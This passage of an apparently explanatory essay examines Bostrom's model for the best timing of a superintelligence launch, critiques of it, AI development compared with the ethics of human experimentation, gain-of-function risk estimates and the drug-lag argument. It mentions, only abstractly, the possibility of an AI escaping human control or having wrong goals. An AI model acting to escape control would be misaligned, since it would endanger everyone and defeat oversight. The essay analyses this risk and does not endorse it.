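| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95% | None | Launch now | Never | Never | Never |
| 95% | 50% | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

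If safety research halves the risk each year, the assumptions about value hardly matter. People who disagree about discounting could still agree to wait three to five years if the starting risk was high. But the best choice depends heavily on those assumptions when safety research makes little or no progress. At a 50 per cent risk with no progress, changing them can switch the best choice from launching now to never launching, and assuming that life after the launch is twice as good switches it back.

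The best launch date is also not necessarily a safe one. Under the assumptions of the last column, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the risk remaining on that date is 20.6 per cent if risk falls by a tenth each year and 4.2 per cent if it halves each year. The remaining risk therefore depends heavily on how fast researchers can make AI safer, which nobody has measured.

Bostrom's allowance for the diminishing value of additional years may be too small. He takes it from health economics research on how people value those years. Someone with the preferences he assumes would refuse the coin flip for a doubled life, but would accept one between instant death and slightly more than two and a half times their remaining years. A person with 40 years left would therefore accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of living about 102 more years. Some people might take that bet, but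 a cautious person probably wouldn't.

### A pause once the system exists

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the time before a launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has a system that could be launched, so safety researchers can study only weaker ones. The second begins once such a system exists. He expects safety research to speed up then, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work, and to slow down again once they have solved the easier problems.

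In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, then by 25 per cent over the next year, so it falls by almost half in 16 months. It then falls by only 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that.

If the system already exists and the middle rate is 5 per cent, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods ends, so the finding that a short pause is best comes largely from the assumption that safety research achieves most of its gains early. This is a reasonable guess, but if researchers needed five years to understand the new system, the best pause would probably be longer.

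The same assumption leads to his advice to hurry beforehand. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is 20 per cent. If people could speed up its arrival as much as they liked, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of the normal date. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires developers to pause with a finished system while rivals are close behind. He admits that a leading company can pause alone only while its lead lasts, and he puts the current lead at a few months.

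He also considers safety tests, the counterpart of a patient's scans before an operation. Testing replaces a fixed launch date with a rule to launch if the results are good and wait if they are bad. The tests he models are weak and usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In the scenario where the system already exists and the middle rate is 5 per cent, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent.

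### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist in the paper. He leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds or the possibility that we live in a simulation. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, for example by shifting development to military projects or less scrupulous countries, or by becoming a permanent ban. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

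Bostrom's wording is sometimes stronger than that. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website says it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the copy on the forum LessWrong has "plausible" in the same sentence. "Plausible" is the better word, since the result depends on several assumptions about medicine and safety research. In a note above the LessWrong copy, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

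### How much depends on the 1,400 years?

Several readers on LessWrong thought the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary. One argued that a lifespan of a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. But under the timing formula, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a million-year lifespan would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the lifespan is very long, making it longer changes the best wait little, because people mainly need to survive long enough to receive it.

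Assuming a smaller gain in lifespan changes the result much more. Bostrom uses the 60-year lifespan only in his now-or-never model, but it can also be put into the timing formula. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is then about four years instead of none. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is nearly 11 years instead of 8 months. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence more or less defeating ageing, and on the treatment reaching nearly everyone. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill the young.

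A heart patient would also ask whether pills could keep her stable while she waited. The equivalent here is medicine that slows ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that it would change the answer. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would add no more to their risk of death than a wait of less than 10 years does now. A critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious omission because a patient can't judge an operation without knowing her chances on the alternative treatment. In reply to a similar suggestion, Bostrom has said that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but that progress has so far been slow.

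The models also equate a failed launch with death and leave out worse outcomes. One reader thought it more likely that a near miss would leave powerful people in control of AI and everyone else in permanent servitude. A patient can likewise survive surgery with severe brain damage, and a careful surgeon mentions that risk. Including outcomes worse than death in the models would lower the highest acceptable risk. Bostrom adjusts in the other direction, noting that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

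### People who exist and people who may exist

Philosophers call Bostrom's restriction to existing people the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who may exist later also count, so extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive now. The surgery analogy leaves out that further loss, because a patient's grandchildren can still be born after an operation kills her, while a launch that kills everyone prevents all later births.

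Bostrom helped to develop this argument. In a 2003 paper, he showed that on the impersonal view, even a very long delay to technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In the new paper, he leaves that view for future work.

One reader on LessWrong objected that this choice decides the answer in advance. If humanity may gamble as much as it likes on long lives for the present generation, and only AI can provide them, the reader argued, then humanity should obviously gamble on AI. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that his title, which ends with "for Existing People", states the restriction. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible position, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies.

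That is a fair defence of the calculations but not of the slogan. Bostrom begins and ends his paper by saying that developing superintelligence is like surgery and not like roulette. He doesn't say in those sentences whose interests count, so the critic was right to complain that they state no such condition.

The two sides also disagreed about what people value. Bostrom said that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and much further ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in plain terms, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. This suggests that most people care somewhat about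 humanity's future, though less than they care about their own families.

Even limited concern for future generations can delay the best launch date considerably. One reader proposed a test in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 per cent and people can expect an average of 774 more years of life. Giving up a tenth of those years allows a wait of nearly 22 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 16 per cent. However, about 42 per cent of the people alive at the start would die before the later launch, compared with 20 per cent before the earlier one.

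### A 97 per cent chance, or 97 per cent of people

In footnote 21, Bostrom says that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. As one reader noticed, this has an awkward consequence in the now-or-never model. A 97 per cent chance that everybody dies has the same value as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the other 3 per cent living for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years in both cases, compared with 40 for doing nothing, so both count as improvements.

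Most people would consider the second deal monstrous. But it would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children and carry on human civilisation, while the first would probably leave nobody. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the first deal is even worse.

Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, and it does not account for how benefits and harms are distributed among people. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match. Some people also object to inequality itself, and the second deal would create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead.

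The point about inequality is a good one, and the critic admitted overlooking it. It gives people a reason to prefer the first deal when they share a risk equally. The distinction between killing and allowing progress helps less, because a company that launched a system it expected to kill everyone would be doing much more than allowing progress.

The objection also shows that the surgery analogy hides a difference between one patient and a population. A patient with a 97 per cent chance of death either dies or survives, but in a population, 97 per cent of people can die while the rest live for centuries. An average over possible outcomes is a natural guide for one person who accepts the risk for herself, but when it is applied to a population, it allows long lives for a few to make up for the deaths of everyone else.

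### Häggström's objections

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but he says in *Full speed ahead!* that the thought of Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. He doesn't dispute the potential benefit, since he thinks the prospects for greatly extending life with a well-aligned superintelligence look excellent.

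Häggström first objects to what he calls a deniability clause. Because Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view without endorsing it, he can publish reckless-looking conclusions and, if anyone protests, answer that they are merely the results of a calculation. Häggström considers this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a speaker promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the impersonal one.

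The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction on LessWrong. He expected people to quote the surgery metaphor without its assumptions, in support of a vague feeling that faster is better. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing. An author can't prevent every misuse, but should word a metaphor more carefully than a formula with six conditions attached, because the metaphor spreads much more easily.

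In his second objection, Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, though Bostrom's own coin-flip example suggests that people dislike such bets. Kulveit added that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and life to remain understandable, and that years of life measure none of these. Bostrom addresses concern for others in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that love for children favours a later launch and love for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

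To explain his alarm, Häggström cites cases in which launching immediately is best even at a 95 per cent risk. Bostrom's tables contain such a case, but it depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching, as the table above shows. Häggström's example is accurate for the simplest version of the model but misleading about the other versions.

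He also complains that the paper never mentions consent. Kulveit had said that the analysis lets a planner choose the date of the surgery and gives the patient's preferences no role. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that he was describing the consequences of each choice without saying who should make it.

### Two meanings of "everyone dies"

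Bostrom's retort to Yudkowsky and Soares relies on changing the meaning of their title. They mean that all people would die together, leaving nobody behind, whereas he means that each person now alive will die at some point, most of them survived by others. If nobody builds superintelligence, today's adults will be dead in 2150, but humanity will very probably still exist.

The better comparison therefore depends on whose survival is at stake. Bostrom is right that roulette is misleading for an individual, who can't make herself safe by refusing to play. None of his critics refutes this, and anyone who argues for a long delay has to count the people who will die during it. For humanity as a whole, holding off is much closer to putting the revolver down, though it still isn't perfectly safe, because a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent other catastrophes.

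A patient with no safe option may still be better off refusing the operation or waiting. Some operations are more dangerous than the disease, and some are worth having only after a delay. A surgeon could correctly tell a healthy woman of 40 that she will die eventually without the operation, but she would still want to know how many of his earlier patients had survived it.

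## Is AI development like medical research on people who never agreed to take part?

A patient who asks a surgeon how many earlier patients survived can still refuse the operation. People who say that AI companies are experimenting on the public complain that nobody outside the companies has that choice. Coxon makes this kind of complaint when he accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." In the same posts, which Ball quotes, Coxon also wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger."

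In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor explicitly compares AI development to medical research on people. She writes that bioethicists drew up rules for human experiments after the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study, but technology companies now test their products on whole populations with no such check. Her examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and urban "living labs" where families get free housing in exchange for serving as test subjects. She calls generative AI an extreme case.

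Taylor writes about students who cheat with ChatGPT, lawyers who file invented citations, and a public that can no longer tell what is real, while Coxon fears a future system that kills everyone. The rules of medical research fit her complaint much better than his.

### What the research rules require

In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for 40 years, deceived them about their condition and kept them from treatment. A newspaper exposed the study in 1972, and Congress set up a commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (keeping harm low and expected benefit high) and justice in sharing the burdens and benefits of research. These require researchers to obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits systematically and select subjects fairly. The commission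 warned against choosing poor, institutionalised or minority people just because they are easy to find or manipulate.

Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* sets out the report's three conditions for consent: people must receive the relevant information, be able to understand it, and be free of unjustifiable pressure to take part.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. Under the declaration, an independent ethics committee must approve a study before it starts. Participants may withdraw at any time without reprisal. If the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits, the researchers must decide whether to continue, change or immediately stop the study.

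| Rule | Counterpart in AI development | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Users can accept or refuse a product after an honest account of its risks | Individual consent from everyone a launch would affect |
| Right to withdraw | Users can close their accounts | Leaving a world that contains superintelligence |
| Independent review | Outside experts could approve or reject a training run or a release | Nothing essential |
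| Fair selection of subjects | Governments could make sure that poor countries share the benefits | Selection itself, since everyone is a subject |
| Stopping when harm appears | A company can halt training or withdraw a model | Stopping an AI that has already escaped human control |

Independent review carries over best to AI development because a committee can do it without everyone's consent. The stopping rule carries over only when harm appears gradually. The committee that monitors a drug trial can end it after a few deaths among several hundred volunteers, but with extinction there would be no interim results to act on. A company would have to stop because of warning signs in weaker systems, which help only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

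The comparison with Tuskegee is unfair to the companies in one respect. The men in that study didn't know what the doctors were doing to them, whereas Altman and Amodei have publicly stated their estimates of the danger. People outside the companies therefore have some information about the risk, though they have no way to refuse exposure to it.

### Consent by clicking

AI companies obtain a kind of consent when users accept the terms of service. The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* points out that LinkedIn's users would have to read 46 pages of legal language to learn that the company may experiment on them. It also objects to a Facebook study. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University manipulated the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without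 telling them, to find out whether emotions spread through social media.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) similarly argues that the terms of AI chat services are too complex for users to understand and fully consent to. Such consent falls short of the Belmont standard, which requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. Companies could fix much of this with a page of plain English, but no consent form would cover people who never open an account.

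Ethical practice is also inconsistent when AI researchers study people directly. According to McKee (2023), about 9 per cent of the papers at two recent AI conferences collected original data from human participants, and fewer than a quarter of those papers confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or payment. Some of the others may have met these standards without reporting it.

### Is a launch research at all?

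A company could reply that it sells products and doesn't do medical research, so the rules don't apply. The Belmont commission considered a similar question about doctors. It defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge, and said a treatment doesn't count as research merely because it is new. But a company that relied on this definition would be ignoring the commission's accompanying advice to doctors, which was to study radically new procedures in formal research at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective.

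US regulations don't cover most of the companies' work. The Common Rule, which turned the Belmont principles into regulation, mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or funds. Even at universities, ethics boards consider only harm to the people in the study. *ESR* (2021) reports that boards treat research on an algorithm as outside the rules because it isn't about a human subject, even if the results could put society at risk. Under the Common Rule, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. *ESR* proposes a separate review, in which a panel considers the risks to society before researchers receive their grants.

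Research ethics rules exist to protect the people in a trial, but Coxon's complaint is on behalf of people outside it. A board that applied the existing rules strictly might approve the work, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use research ethics to argue against the race to superintelligence.

Calling AI development an "experiment" may also misplace the blame. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer notes that people object when a company tests two versions of something on unwitting users, but not when powerful people impose an untested version on everybody. She calls this the A/B illusion, and argues that the experiment is sometimes more ethical because it shows which version is better. A launch of superintelligence would not have that benefit, because it would expose everybody at once and leave no comparison group.

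### One operating date for the whole ward

In the surgery model, the patient decides for herself. A launch is more like an operation on a hospital ward where the surgeon must treat every patient on the same day or none at all. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor would have reason to choose an earlier day than the young and secure. They have less to lose, and the old and sick also have less time to wait for better odds.

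Under his timing formula, the best launch date varies widely with how long a person can expect to live without superintelligence. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch gives everyone another 1,400 years on average. Someone who can expect five more years does best with an immediate launch. Someone with ten years left should wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. By then the risk would have fallen to 13 per cent, but about 92 per cent of the people who expected five more years would have died.

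Bostrom considers the objection that the poor might have a reason to wait because poor countries have young populations. He replies that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones. He also considers the view that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, which would give more weight to the interests of the young and make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

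Research ethicists have good reason to be suspicious when somebody says the worst off should welcome a gamble, since desperate people are the easiest to recruit. But keeping people out of risky research can also harm them. In the 1980s, AIDS activists in the United States demanded access to experimental drugs because they expected to die without them, and fair access to trials became a question of justice too. Bostrom's argument resembles theirs, except that the activists were speaking for themselves.

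Bostrom uses people's life expectancy and quality of life to infer what they should want. He grants in a footnote that their stated preferences may differ, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about future generations, or have a beloved grandchild with decades to live. He also leaves aside how the benefits would be shared between countries. This matters a great deal to the poor, because the gamble is attractive to them only if the new medicine reaches them. The Declaration of Helsinki allows researchers to study a vulnerable group only if the group stands to benefit from the results.

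Kulveit's objection about the patient's wishes is therefore stronger for a ward than for one patient. In his reply, Bostrom also said that the outcome with AI will probably come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the practical question is how to nudge those processes. This forecast is realistic, but it removes much of the analogy's appeal, since risky surgery is acceptable largely because the patient agreed to it, and a surgeon who operated on a ward through an illegitimate process would lose his licence.

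### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström says the driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. OpenAI released the model the day after the date on the paper, and no such catastrophe followed. But a safe landing wouldn't show that the driver was right to jump. Häggström acknowledges, though, that five minutes is a very small benefit to set against a risk.

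Despite this example, Häggström doubts that medical consent can be extended to projects that affect everyone. He draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No large project can go ahead if each person has a veto, but without a veto people can't opt out, so the arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström instead wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

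No existing institution could hold such a vote, and in medicine a majority of patients can't consent on behalf of the rest. Häggström wants the risk to be politically authorized, which is a reasonable demand, but it no longer comes from research ethics.

A single vote might not be enough either. Häggström warns that a risk that seems tolerable for one release adds up over many. If each release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the cumulative chance would pass one half at the 35th release. Participants in a medical study agree to a particular protocol, and researchers must ask again before they try something else.

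### Risks that governments impose

Governments regularly expose people to risks without asking each of them. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a fine on a man who had refused a compulsory smallpox vaccination, although the vaccine harmed a few recipients. Governments also build roads knowing that people will die on them, including some who opposed them.

Since 1996, the FDA has made an exception to the consent requirement for some emergency trials on patients who are unable to consent, for example because they are unconscious. The condition must be life-threatening, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must be likely enough to benefit the patients themselves. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand and announce the trial publicly. These last two requirements are probably the part of research ethics that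 AI companies could copy most directly, though consulting a community is still far weaker than getting its agreement.

Several things make the public decisions legitimate. Officials who answer to voters authorise them, under laws that people can challenge in court. The people at risk normally share the benefit, as when an ambulance uses the new road to reach someone who objected to it. Hansson has proposed that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Governments can also compensate victims, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries, and they can reverse their decisions. In 1999, US health officials stopped recommending a new rotavirus vaccine after it caused bowel obstructions in some infants, and the maker withdrew it.

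A launch of superintelligence could meet some of these conditions. A legislature could require evidence before authorising it, and governments could spread the benefits. But nobody could reverse extinction or compensate its victims, and one country's voters can't authorise a risk to everyone else. The comparison with roads and vaccines is a good answer to anyone who demands everyone's consent, but it doesn't justify letting a private company decide alone, because the authority over roads and vaccines belongs to governments.

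The same conditions apply to a ban on superintelligence, which would also decide for everyone, including sick people who would rather accept the risk of building it. Individual consent can't settle the matter in their favour, because a patient's right to refuse a risky procedure doesn't include a right to impose it on other patients. But they could fairly demand that whoever imposes the ban take their deaths into account.

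### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some medical research already exposes the whole world to risk. In the most disputed kind of gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. They hope to learn which natural strains to watch and to help prepare vaccines. The laboratory workers have accepted the danger, but an accident could start a pandemic among people who never agreed to the risk.

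| Source: gain-of-function research | Target: advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Scientists and their funders | AI companies and their investors |
| Escape of an altered pathogen | Loss of control over an AI |
| Vaccines and better warning of pandemics | New medicine and other benefits |
| People outside the laboratory | People outside the company |

The dispute became public in 2011, after two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, made bird flu transmissible between mammals. In a 2014 article in *PLoS Medicine*, Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani applied the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 rules for medical experiments, to such work. The public were not research subjects, but Lipsitch and Galvani argued that the Code's principle still applied, so experiments that endanger life need benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods can't provide.

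In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Two months later, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the danger in the journal *mBio*. They multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths in the resulting pandemic.

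US records showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or 0.2 per cent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection would spread widely. Together, these figures give a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic. Multiplying by their range of possible death tolls, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

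Fouchier replied in the same journal that records from other laboratories were of little use for judging his own, which had additional safeguards and vaccinated staff. He lowered the probability for each safeguard in turn and estimated that such an event would happen less than once in about 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Accident records of US laboratories | Safeguards in his own laboratory |
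| How often an accident leads to spread | Once in roughly 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than once in about 33 billion years |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | Below 0.05, even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people |

The last figure in Fouchier's column is 1.4 billion divided by 33 billion. The two sides' probabilities differ by a factor of at least three million.

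Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not fit a particular one. But his method gives a reliable number only if the safeguards fail independently, and one careless worker or a building fault could defeat several at once. Ten years without an infection can't confirm his figure either, because they show only that the yearly risk is probably below 30 per cent (by the rule of dividing three by the number of trials). The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also doubtful, since it requires a virus that spreads like pandemic flu while killing a very large share of the people it infects.

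The US government commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the risks and benefits. The firm finished its report, which ran to more than a thousand pages, in 2016. Gryphon mostly calculated relative risks, such as how much more dangerous an altered strain would be than a natural one, because it had too little data on human error and unreported accidents for firm absolute figures. It described the benefits mainly in words, so readers could see both the risks and the benefits but couldn't calculate the difference between them.

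Writing everything down did not make the estimates agree, even though gain-of-function research has accident records, which AI lacks for superintelligence. It did make the disagreement more specific, because people could argue about which records applied, whether the safeguards were independent, and whether vaccine makers needed this research at all. It also narrowed the dispute. In May 2016, the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight.

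The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. Reviewers had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could do the same job. They also had to consider ethical values, including respect for persons and justice from the Belmont Report. Nobody asked the people at risk for consent, so in practice officials' judgement replaced it.

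In May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The halt covered research in the United States until a new policy was ready, and research in countries such as China and Iran. He gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the previous administration's rules, but the office missed the deadline that September. The order followed years of argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute, and was issued without any agreement on how many deaths to expect for each year a laboratory operates.

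Taken at face value, the published estimates support Coxon's claim that no other activity is as dangerous as AI development. Hubinger's 10 per cent within a decade comes to about 83 million expected deaths a year, as many as about 60 laboratories would cause at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, so it is less well grounded than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, which starts from a count of infections.

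The physician Vinay Prasad thinks gain-of-function research on pathogens is more likely to do harm than good, but he isn't very worried about AI. He believes it would be biologically hard to make a virus that killed everyone, and he asks how likely such a catastrophe would be without AI. His two views are compatible because there have been many laboratory infections but no known case of a superintelligence escaping.

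The US government could pause gain-of-function research quickly because it funded much of it. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so withholding grants would barely slow them down. Trump's 2025 order had the same limit with privately funded biology. He could only ask officials to propose a strategy and identify where they would need new laws.

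## Does slowing AI cost lives in the way that delaying a drug does?

The pauses in gain-of-function research may also have caused harm by delaying any vaccine the research might have helped produce. People who oppose slowing AI make a similar argument about many more lives. They argue that if AI will cure diseases, each year of delay kills the people it would have saved that year.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI costs lives in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he wrote that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because somebody prevented the AI that would have saved them. Fortune (2023) asked in response whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and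 medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. His firm was still promoting the essay in January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode from 2023.

"Murder" is the wrong word for slowing AI, since the people who want to do it don't intend anyone's death. If the word did apply to them, it would apply at least as well to a company that knowingly took a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. But the argument against delay doesn't depend on the word, because a preventable death is a loss whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

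*The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the reasoning in more detail. It responds to Josh Cason, who had criticised the proposed moratorium on AI on behalf of people with terminal illnesses who can't wait for it to end. About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that matched them could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think it might come within years of such AI. The essay still favours slowing down. Its writer has grandparents in their nineties and thinks hastening AI might be their best chance of living much longer, but considers the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe too high.

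Dario Amodei of Anthropic has come to a similar view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and predicted that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he now wants the companies to slow down. A person can therefore accept everything Andreessen says about medicine and still reject his conclusion, if the delay improves safety enough.

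### The drug lag

The argument resembles an old complaint about the FDA. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug makers to prove that a new medicine was effective as well as safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman reported that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He found little evidence that the missing drugs were mainly useless ones, and he estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines would have. At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where several useful drugs had gone on sale years earlier. People came to call this delay the drug lag.

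Economists attribute the lag to how people blame regulators. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and newspapers and congressional committees want to know who let it through. If it delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families usually never learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore be too cautious.

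Later studies complicated Peltzman's result. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas reported in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules, so much of the American decline had causes other than stricter rules. Delay also sometimes protected Americans, as it did with the heart drug practolol. British doctors prescribed it for several years before they discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

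Tomas Philipson and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a 2008 study. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson's team estimated that the faster decisions were worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life to patients and companies together. They also estimated that drugs from the same period that companies later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. The lowest estimate of the gain was two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss. But the gains are less certain than they sound, because the team calculated them in dollars and then converted them into years of life.

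This is good evidence that delay can do more harm than haste, at least for drugs that had already been through trials. It applies only partly to AI. Wardell could point to medicines that British patients were already taking, but superintelligence is not yet curing people in any country. The 1992 law also sped up only the final review and left the trials in place.

The explanation based on blame fits AI even less well. Officials would face hearings after a limited AI disaster, and might become too cautious as a result. But if an official allowed a launch that killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame them. Delay would also have visible and powerful victims, since AI companies and their investors know what a pause would cost them and can lobby against it.

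### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the 8.2 billion people in the UN's estimate for 2024. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, then 0.76 per cent of the people alive today would die because of a year's delay, while extinction would kill everyone. So among people alive today, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

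If someone puts the risk at 10 per cent, a year of safety work would have to lower it to about 9.2 per cent to make up for the deaths caused by the delay. At 1 per cent, the work would have to remove three-quarters of the risk, which is much less likely. Below 0.76 per cent, no amount of safety work in that year could make up for the deaths. People who disagree about slowing AI may therefore agree about the value of a cure and differ only on how large the risk is, or how much researchers could reduce it in the time.

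The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.76 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent only deaths from cancer | 0.12 points |
| AI would give everyone it saved 10 more years, and extinction would cost each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and people born in the next century also count | 0.29 points |
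| AI would prevent every death and also remove other extinction risks of 0.1 per cent a year | 0.86 points |

The figure of 188,000 cancer deaths a week in the cancer row comes from Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. That is almost 10 million deaths a year.

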